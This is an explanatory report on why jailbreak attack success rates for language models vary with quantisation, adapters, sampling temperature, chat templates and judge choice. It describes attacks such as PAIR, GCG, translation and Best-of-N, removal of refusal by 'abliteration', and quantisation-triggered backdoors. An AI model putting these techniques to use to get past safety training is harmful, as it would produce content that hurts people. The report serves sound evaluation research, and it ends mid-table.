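# What tests of language models' adversarial robustness miss when quantisation, adapters and sampling settings vary

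## What does a robustness test of a language model measure?

A language model's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries hard to get them answered. Developers, academic researchers and outside auditors test it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks work. The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which describes the model as the testers set it up.

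Other people then use the model in other set-ups. A company may run a compressed copy so that it can use cheaper hardware. A hobbyist may add a small file of extra weights to give the model a new skill. Most chat software picks the words of a reply partly at random. Each of these changes the system that receives the harmful request. A model's *configuration* is everything that determines how it answers: the weights and their numerical precision, any added weights, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the chat template that marks who is speaking, the sampling settings and the serving software. A *build* is one specific version of the weights, such as the original or a compressed copy.

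### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A long reply takes hundreds of such choices, and each depends on the earlier ones, so a different token near the start can lead to a quite different reply.

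A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests during alignment, the stage of training after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Alignment uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and makes the accepted reply more probable. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the request is for a way to embezzle money. The accepted reply declines and points out that embezzlement is a felony, while the rejected one starts to explain. After alignment, a harmful request makes tokens that open a refusal likely and tokens that open a compliant answer unlikely, but the weights contain no separate rule that blocks the request. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites evidence that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

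A *jailbreak* is a prompt written or optimised to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) sorts the known methods into three families. In the first, another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to the target model's replies. The second hides the request in a cipher or another encoding. The third uses gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights, to search for an effective string of text. These gradient-based methods need a copy of a model's weights, though not always the target's own.

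### The usual test

The tester starts from a list of harmful requests, applies an attack to each, sends the resulting prompt to the model and records the reply. A *judge*, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, then decides whether the reply counts as harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge finds a harmful reply. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined each stage of this procedure in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* and found that the commonly used lists hold only 100 to 500 requests.

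The attack success rate (ASR) is normally the share of requests for which at least one attack works, rather than the share of individual attempts that work. If an attacker tries 25 different prompts for one request and only the last works, many tests count one success out of one request, a rate of 100%. Counting each prompt separately would give 4%.

### Three settings that vary in use

Developers normally release and test a model with each weight stored in 16 bits, which this report calls full precision. *Quantisation* rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. If the permitted values are 0.25 apart, for example, a weight of 0.37 is rounded to 0.25, an error of −0.12. Using eight bits instead of four raises the number of possible values from 16 to 256. If the values were therefore sixteen times closer together, the same weight would be rounded to 0.375, an error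 of 0.005.

Practical methods fit a separate grid to each small group of weights. The default 4-bit format of mlx-lm, the conversion tool that Kaya used, has groups of 64 weights and takes up 4.5 bits per weight, including the description of each grid. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size of the original. Its many small errors combine to change the scores for the next token, and only measurement can show whether they make refusals more or less likely.

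An *adapter* leaves the original weights alone and adds something to them. The usual type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model has a matrix of weights W, the adapted model computes with

W + BA

in which B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one (a scaling factor often multiplies their product). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A matrix B with 8 columns and a matrix A with 8 rows hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. That saving is why people can train adapters cheaply and pass them around as small files. The product BA is nevertheless as large as W and can change every entry in it, so the size of the file is a poor guide to how far the model's behaviour moves.

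Sampling settings leave the weights untouched and govern the choice of each token. Write z_i for the score, or logit, of token i. The probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*. This formula is the softmax function with its inputs divided by T. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

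| Token | Logit | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero, and software switches to it when a user sets the temperature to 0, because the formula would divide by zero. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. *Large Language Models*, a University of Washington lecture, covers the two common ways of doing so. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the example above keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities add up to 0.92,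 drops "that", and rescales the remaining probabilities to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

These settings can change how often the same weights comply with a harmful request, because a compliant opening can have a low but nonzero probability. Suppose that, after some harmful request, the only token leading to a compliant answer has the probabilities of "that" in the table. Greedy decoding never selects it. Sampling selects it in about one reply in twelve at T = 1 and about one in fifty at T = 0.5. Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes it.

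### The quantity behind the percentage

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the ASR as an estimate of a probability that the tester cannot observe directly, namely the chance that an attack of a stated kind succeeds on a harmful request of a stated kind. They draw an analogy with a clinical trial, where nobody would compare two-year survival among patients on a new drug with three-year survival among patients on the standard treatment, however many patients took part. Success rates from different tests often measure different quantities too, but this is harder to notice because they all have the same name.

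Once the tester has chosen the requests, four other choices determine what a robustness test measures: the attacker's resources, the model's configuration, the judge, and the rule for combining several attempts at the same request. Resources include time, computing power and the number of times the attacker may revise a prompt. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR, an attack in which a second model revises the prompts, against Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the most effective of the three instruction templates they tried for the attacking model, the success rate rose from 24% after one round to 69% after three, although the target model had not changed.

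Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues show that the measured success rate also depends on the model's configuration. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GCG, a gradient-based method, while varying settings on which careful researchers might reasonably differ. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the chat template that Meta recommends, and on 85% with one from a popular software library. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, with Meta's template, gave 71%. Leaving out the system message gave 47%. In a test of about a hundred requests, the six-point difference between full precision and 8 bits could be due to chance, but the thirty-point drop without the system message is too large to dismiss that way.

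The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one translation-based attack scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model acted as judge. The rule for combining attempts also affects the score. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack reached 89% and another 31%. The first had drawn 392 replies to each request and picked out the most promising, whereas the second had drawn only one. The rate of getting at least one success in N attempts, written ASR@N, is a different quantity from the success rate for a single attempt.

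These percentages may all be correct for the configurations in which they were measured, but they may not hold for others. A test at full precision estimates how the full-precision build responds to the attack, and applying the result to a 4-bit copy requires separate evidence. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues. Testing more requests would narrow that interval, but it would still apply only to the full-precision build.

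### The common default

Most published tests use the released weights at full precision, with no adapter, and generate one reply per prompt, often with greedy decoding. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, observe that safety evaluations usually treat precision and temperature as fixed implementation details. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues call greedy decoding "currently the dominant setup" in robustness research. It is convenient, and its repeatability helps others check a result. In a second paper from the same group, *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) show that GCG in its standard form runs hundreds of rounds of optimisation and then generates one reply, which takes up less than 0.01% of the computation. Tests usually leave out adapters because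 most adapters do not exist yet when a developer tests the base model.

For *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, researchers collected replies from unquantised copies of four large models so that rounding could not affect the results. This is good practice for comparing judges, but it leaves open how quantised copies would have replied. The researchers did not use greedy decoding; the temperatures they list include 0.6 and 0.7. Studies of attacks do not always use greedy decoding either. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 in the original evaluations of three well-known attacks. In that paper's own experiments, one of the three attacks succeeded on 2% of requests at temperature 0 and on 20% at temperature 1, with the model otherwise in its ordinary state.

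Ordinary use is different. Jurafsky and Martin write that in practice people do not use greedy decoding with large language models, because it produces generic and repetitive text. Nguyen and colleagues note that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a default temperature of 0.8. According to Kaya, the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, and their makers and users tend to check only that the copies are still capable.

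The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is one exception. The developer ran its safety suite on the 16-bit model and on two quantised versions that it had also prepared, one in FP8 and one in NVFP4. The model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4, while its compliance with harmless requests stayed between 81.5% and 82.1%. These results are direct evidence about the builds tested, which users of third-party copies seldom have for their own builds. The results do not extend to copies that other people make by other methods, and the averages could hide opposite changes on individual requests.

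### Accident and intent

A change of configuration can unintentionally weaken a model. For example, a firm that trains a model on its own documents to make it a better assistant may also make it refuse less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separated the effect of new training data from that of the training procedure, which included LoRA and quantisation, by also training models on the models' own output. Safety fell only slightly in those models and much further in models trained on new data, which suggests that the data was the main cause.

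An attacker can start from a known weakness and design an attack around it. Kaya cites research in which attackers engineered the rounding error so that a model behaved harmlessly at full precision but misbehaved once quantised. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training directly, and a user without them can exploit random sampling by repeating a request until the model gives a harmful reply.

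Tests on many ordinary 4-bit builds give an auditor some idea of what to expect from the next one, provided that its maker used a similar method and wasn't trying to weaken it. They give very little reassurance about a file from an unknown source. The auditor has to test such a file directly, because an attacker would have chosen it for being unlike the average.

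## Why do two tests of the same model give different success rates?

Two careful testers can take the same full-precision model, run what both describe as the same attack, and report success rates many points apart. Part of the gap is random error, because each tester tried a limited number of requests and another batch would have given a somewhat different rate. Trying more requests reduces this error. Systematic error, such as a judge mistaking nonsense for dangerous advice, pushes the result in one direction however many requests the tester tries. The testers may also have sent the model slightly different text without noticing, in which case they measured different things. Any of these can change the success rate more than quantisation, an adapter or a sampling setting does.

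### How much is chance?

A robustness test resembles an opinion poll. The tester wants the success rate over all requests of a certain kind and has only a sample of them. If the observed rate is p and the sample holds n requests, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the earlier example of 75 successes in 150 requests, the square root is 0.041 and the interval runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues use a more exact formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives 41.7% to 58.3% and also works for rates close to 0% or 100%. If many testers drew their own samples and calculated such intervals, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

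The interval's width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many requests. A test of 600 requests with 300 successes would narrow the interval to about 46% to 54%, while one of 50 requests with 25 successes would widen it to about 36% to 64%. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues point out that random sampling of replies adds further noise, and that real attackers may make requests quite unlike those in a benchmark.

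Adding requests to a test makes its success rate more precise, but not more accurate if they are the wrong requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare attacks. Some of those filed under adult content asked for tips on dating apps or how subscription sites charge. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without having done anything wrong.

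### The text around the request

A chat model receives the user's words inside a chat template, which marks the role of each message. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists three common roles: the user, the assistant (the model itself) and the system. The markers are special tokens that differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses a pair of instruction markers around the user's message, whereas Zephyr-7B, which is derived from a Mistral model, uses a label for each speaker. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

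The system message, or system prompt, can run to many pages in a commercial product, but it can also be very short. Meta's example for Llama 3.1 contains only the model's knowledge cutoff date, the current date and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". A tester might think it safe to leave this message out because nothing in it concerns harmful requests.

Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and changed one detail of the set-up at a time. They counted a request as a success if any prompt the attack produced along the way worked.

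| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's template, system message, strict token filter, 16 bits | 77% |
| Default template of Hugging Face's library | 85% |
| Token filter from the attack's public code | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the attack text | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The token filter in the table discards token sequences that no typed text would produce. GCG can produce these sequences because it searches among tokens rather than letters. A tester who doesn't discard them counts attacks that no ordinary user could carry out.

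With a system message, the success rates range from 71% to 85%, or from 73% to 85% excluding the 8-bit copy. The approximate formula gives an interval of about 69% to 85% around the reference result, which includes every row except the last. A request-by-request comparison might show that some of the smaller differences are real, but the published totals don't allow one. The drop to 47% is too large to be due to chance, and its direction is unexpected because the model resisted the attack better without the system message that Meta recommends.

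The direction of this effect varies between models. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that applying the chat template lowered success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but raised them on Qwen3-4B. Testers therefore can't correct for a missing template by applying the same adjustment to every model.

Two tests of the same model can give different success rates because one handles tokens incorrectly. Llama 2 begins every reply with a token that stands for a space, and the software drops it when it turns the tokens back into text. When Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama-2-7B for 250 rounds, it succeeded 91% of the time if it accounted for this token and 63% if it didn't. The faulty version spent some of its optimisation trying to make the model produce an ordinary word where it always produces a space. Someone who read the faulty version's transcripts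 would have seen nothing wrong and might have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

Templates can also change after a model's release. In the Hugging Face discussion *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin reported that an update had changed a model's default template to insert a system message with the cutoff date and the current date, even if the user had not asked for one. Two testers who downloaded the files a week apart could therefore have sent the model different text while describing their set-ups in the same words.

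The attack's own settings also affect the success rate. In the PAIR tests by Maple and colleagues, the best of the three sets of instructions succeeded on 69% of requests against Mistral-7B, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 93%. Reporting only the best set doesn't show how a typical one performs, and it understates what an attacker could achieve by trying them all.

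### What the judge counts

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the results with three judges. Keyword matching counts a success when a reply contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives each reply a risk score and counts anything above 0.5. The model judge was Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, which followed the written instructions of a published scoring scheme called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply is. The published formula combines them as

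score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal always scores 0. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores 0.625, which counts as a success because it is above the 0.5 threshold.

The judges gave very different pictures of the same attacks. The table shows four of the eight, with the three target models combined:

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
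| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional scenario) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack puts a request into a language that models have seen little of in training, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that had gone to the classifier and found that 31 merely translated the request. For example, when asked for a letter falsely accusing someone to their employer, the model returned a garbled English description of such a letter. Keyword matching counts a reply like that as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no help.

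Readers can't correct for the scoring method just by discounting the keyword rule's results, because the other methods also disagree with each other. In the DeepInception row, the model judge counted 56 successes in 150, while the classifier counted none.

The model judge's scores can't be treated as the true success rates either. Nguyen and colleagues did not systematically check them against human labels, and the judge, Qwen3-30B, had also written the persuasive rewordings it scored. It marked all 50 of those attacks on Vicuna as successes. The scoring methods also didn't always cover the same replies. When an attack produced several, keyword matching accepted a success in any of them, while the classifier scored only one that another model had selected. The human reading of the Vicuna replies is good evidence that keyword matching badly overstated the translation attack's success, but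 the size of the other errors is unknown.

### Checking judges against people

Precision and recall measure how well a judge agrees with human readers. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, so low recall means that it misses many of them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate that each judge would report. By human majority vote, about 45% of the replies were harmful.

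| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The replies are identical in every row. A tester who used the smallest Qwen model would report an almost perfectly safe system, while one who used HarmBench's own classifier would report that most attacks worked. The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might have improved their recall. The result shows that a plausible-looking model judge can miss nearly all the harmful replies, but not that all model judges do.

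The HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 90% of replies in this comparison, but it did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked four models with five methods and kept only the replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. Human readers labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted a reply as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, whether or not its instructions would have worked in practice.

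Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, then scored a selection of replies, half of them harmful. On average they did only slightly better than chance. On replies to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so a vote among judges cannot replace human labels.

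The two studies are compatible, because they tested judges on different kinds of replies. Gao used a mixture that included many easy cases. Schwinn and colleagues used only replies that another judge had already flagged, and this selection makes them unusually hard to classify. Their "coin flip" is therefore closer to the accuracy to expect on the replies that decide the success rate than to the accuracy over a whole test, in which plain refusals may make up most of the replies. Because people labelled only flagged replies, the study provides little evidence of how much harm the original judge missed.

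### Many replies, many chances to be wrong

False alarms matter more when a test collects many replies to each request and needs only one success. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B the same 50 requests without any attack and drew 100 replies to each at a temperature of 0.8. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero by all three judges. With 100 replies, the rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

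Some of that rise is real, because repetition gives the model more opportunities to comply. But the gap between 42% and 100% is largely due to the judge. Some of the replies that passed were incoherent but contained words from the request. One such reply in a hundred is enough for a keyword rule to record a success.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K replies is

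1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge's false-alarm rate f is only 1% per reply and its mistakes are independent, it would record a false success for 39.5% of requests after 50 replies and for 63% after 100. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a judge that misreads one reply to a request will tend to misread similar ones. False successes would then accumulate more slowly, but they would still increase with the number of replies. Schwinn and colleagues found a case in which Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, had the highest success rate of the attacks compared before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

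A judge that is itself a language model can also give different verdicts on the same reply when the tester lets it sample its verdict instead of always taking the more probable one. A possible remedy is to ask for k verdicts and count a success only if all k are "harmful". If each verdict is independently "harmful" with probability q, the reply counts as a success with probability q^k. For q = 0.9 and k = 10, that probability is about 35%.

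Under these two rules, raising the judge's temperature can move the success rate in opposite directions. Suppose a test yields 100 replies. For 20 of them the judge leans towards "harmful", with a logit two units higher for that verdict than for "harmless". For the other 80 it leans just as far the other way. The softmax formula then gives these expected success rates:

| Judge's temperature | One verdict | Ten verdicts, all "harmful" |
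|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 17% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% |

At a temperature of 1, each verdict has a 12% chance of going against the judge's leaning. Under the one-verdict rule, the 80 harmless-looking replies add nine or ten false successes, while the 20 harmful-looking ones lose only two or three. Under the ten-verdict rule, hardly any of the 80 pass, and most of the 20 fail because they receive at least one "harmless" verdict. The single-verdict rate rises here because most replies look harmless to the judge. If most looked harmful, it would fall, as the ten-verdict rate does. An attack that stops at its first "harmful" verdict inflates the single-verdict rate further, because it selects for verdicts that are "harmful" by chance.

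Judge temperature can inflate success rates under one rule and deflate them under another, so a claim about either effect needs to state the rule. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the variation in its verdicts but doesn't make them correct, and a judge that leans towards the wrong verdict will then give it consistently.

### When the error differs between models

If a judge exaggerated every result by the same amount, comparisons between models would survive. Chouldechova and colleagues show why this is too much to hope for. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags. The rate it reports will on average be

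TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each system correctly. The measured success rate can still be 60% for the first system and 46% for the second if the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. This happens if it flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second.

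Testing the 60% system with more requests would make the result more misleading in one respect, because the interval would narrow around the wrong rate. The true rate is 50%. With 150 requests, the interval is about 52% to 68%, and with 15,000 it is 59% to 61%.

Beyer and colleagues found that an automatic judge's errors had widened the gap in a comparison by Guan and colleagues of two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge rated 87.5% of o1's replies to 313 harmful requests as safe, and 78.9% of Claude's. If the models were equally robust, chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in a thousand. Human labels for the same benchmark put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The judge had wrongly marked safe replies from both models as harmful, but more than twice as many from Claude.

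The same group also compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a StrongREJECT model, on 5.27 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. The HarmBench classifier gave higher success rates throughout, but the size of the gap varied. It reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, and it differed noticeably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. The choice between these judges can therefore change how models or attacks rank.

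A tester who knows the judge's error rates can undo their average effect by turning the formula round:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems in the example then come out at 50%. Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, also recommended by Gao, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. It works for judges that mainly raise false alarms. In Gao's data, it lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. It cannot account for harmful replies that the judge missed, so Qwen2.5-7B's rate stays at 8%. Both corrections need human labels for replies like those in the test. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, which is enough to show that a judge is badly wrong but leaves its exact error rates uncertain.

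A judge's error rate may differ between two builds of one model, just as it may between two models. If a 4-bit copy writes less coherently than the original, the judge could make more mistakes on its replies, and the measured success rate would change even if the copy complied no more often. Using the same judge for both builds does not prevent this, so the tester has to have people read a sample of replies from each.

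## Does quantisation make a model easier to attack?

Quantisation makes some models easier to attack and others harder, and often makes no measurable difference. In the most carefully controlled experiment so far, one small model complied with harmful requests more often at 4 bits, another complied less often, and a third showed no clear change. The result depended on the particular errors that rounding introduced, which differ from one quantisation method to the next, and the number of bits did not predict it.

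### How the methods choose their rounding

Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, moves each weight to the closest permitted value. It treats all weights alike, although the same error does more damage in some weights than in others. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used alternatives, first run sample text (calibration data) through the model to find out which errors matter most.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel some of the error. Suppose two weights of 0.37 multiply inputs that are always equal, and the permitted values are 0.25 apart. Together they should contribute 0.74 times the input. Round-to-nearest makes both 0.25, for a total of 0.50. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.25 and adds the missing 0.12 to the second, which becomes 0.49 and rounds to 0.50, for a total of 0.75. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the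 errors don't cancel as fully.

AWQ protects the weights that multiply large inputs, where a rounding error has the most effect. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which would leave the result unchanged if there were no rounding. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.25, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.25, an error of 0.12. With a factor of 2, the weight becomes 0.74, rounds to 0.75 and acts as 0.375, an error of only 0.005. Too large a factor would widen the rounding steps for the other weights in the group, so AWQ searches for a compromise.

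The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, has its own file format, GGUF, and family of rounding methods, the k-quants. The 4-bit k-quant divides weights into blocks of 32 and groups eight blocks together so that it can also compress the description of each block's grid. The common version, Q4_K_M, keeps some of the more sensitive matrices at 6 bits. In the models Kaya tested, it averages 5.00 bits per weight, compared with 4.50 for copies that the mlx-lm tool makes with round-to-nearest, GPTQ or AWQ.

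Two 4-bit copies of one model can therefore contain very different errors. Kaya compared the errors matrix by matrix in two models, using their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The median cosine between GPTQ and round-to-nearest was 0.31 in one model and 0.32 in the other. It was 0.11 and 0.07 between MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and round-to-nearest. The errors were still similar in size, at 9% to 12% of the size of the matrix.

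### One model complied more, another less

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, three chat models that fit on a laptop. Kaya gave the 16-bit original and the 4-bit copy of each model the same prompts, with greedy decoding and a limit of 128 tokens per reply. A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the request asked. Kaya wrote down the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting data.

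The models were tested in two ways. In the supplied-opening test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. These openings came from an "abliterated" copy of each model, from which Kaya had removed the tendency to refuse. Refusal is concentrated in those early tokens, so a weakening of it should be easiest to detect once they have been supplied. In the jailbreak test, the models received 400 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and generated their replies from the first token.

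With the opening supplied, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies judged harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after 4-bit quantisation. On 68 requests only the 4-bit copy gave a harmful reply, and on 33 only the original did. If quantisation had no effect, each of these 101 requests would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests (McNemar's test). The other two models showed no significant change.

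On the jailbreaks, only Llama-3.2-3B changed significantly, and in the opposite direction. The original complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Only the original complied on 54 prompts and only the copy on 13. Chance would produce a split this uneven about once in two million tests. Compliance fell by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 3.8 for Qwen3-4B, but neither change was significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

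The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its rate on 250 plainly worded safe requests stayed at about 17%. This suggests that the model reacted to the style of a prompt more than to its content, and had not become better at recognising harm. Kaya did not plan the comparison of jailbreak-style requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

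Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the supplied-opening test by hand, without knowing which build had written which reply. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose by 19.4 points, three times the judge's estimate. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the length limit. About 85% of the 4-bit copy's replies reached it, and many broke off soon after starting to comply. Kaya usually counted such replies as harmful, and the judge usually did not.

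The 95% interval for the human estimate is very wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya read only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had labelled neither reply harmful, so each one stood for about 16 requests. The human labels are much better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size, and they cover only the supplied-opening test. The evidence for Llama's drop comes from automated judges, although a second one, Llama Guard, also measured a drop, of 7.2 points, and tripling the length limit on a subset of prompts made no difference.

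### Why changed labels prove little

Before attributing any effect to 4-bit rounding, Kaya measured how much the labels change after a negligible change to the model. The *null build* was an 8-bit copy, changed so slightly that its average behaviour should stay the same. The 8-bit copies assigned reference text almost exactly the same probability as the originals did. But in the supplied-opening test, only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies, for the three models in turn, matched the originals' word for word, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests.

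Running the original model twice gave identical text, so the software did not cause the label changes. A more likely cause is that many replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their ranking and so change the rest of the reply. Labels changed in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so the rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 points.

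*Churn* is the share of prompts whose label differs between two builds, in either direction. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the original gave a harmful reply, c the number on which only the new build did, and n the total. Then

churn = (b + c) / n

shift in the rate = (c − b) / n

Two of the 4-bit copies in the supplied-opening test had almost the same churn:

| 4-bit copy | Only original harmful (b) | Only copy harmful (c) | Churn | Shift |
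|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 | 68 | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 points |

An auditor who looked only at churn would conclude that quantisation affected both models equally. Random sampling alone produces about as much churn. When Kaya drew two replies to each request from the same 16-bit weights at a temperature of 0.7, the labels disagreed on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

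*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of rounding. The key-value cache holds intermediate results for the tokens a model has already processed, and serving software can store it in fewer bits without changing the weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B complied with 10.6% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, but it began refusing a similar number of others, so its refusal rate across all 520 requests stayed at 72.7%.

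A harmful reply is still a failure even if quantisation makes the reply to another prompt safer. But finding harmful requests that only the 4-bit copy answered doesn't show that the copy is less safe, because the original may have answered just as many that the copy refused.

### Was it the rounding, or any change of that size?

A 4-bit copy of a model differs from the original by a fixed set of small rounding errors in its weights. Any disturbance of that size might have made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less so. To test this, Kaya built 16-bit models with altered versions of the rounding errors in each weight matrix. One version reversed the errors' signs. Others shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, replaced them with random noise of the same overall size, or halved or doubled them.

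| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
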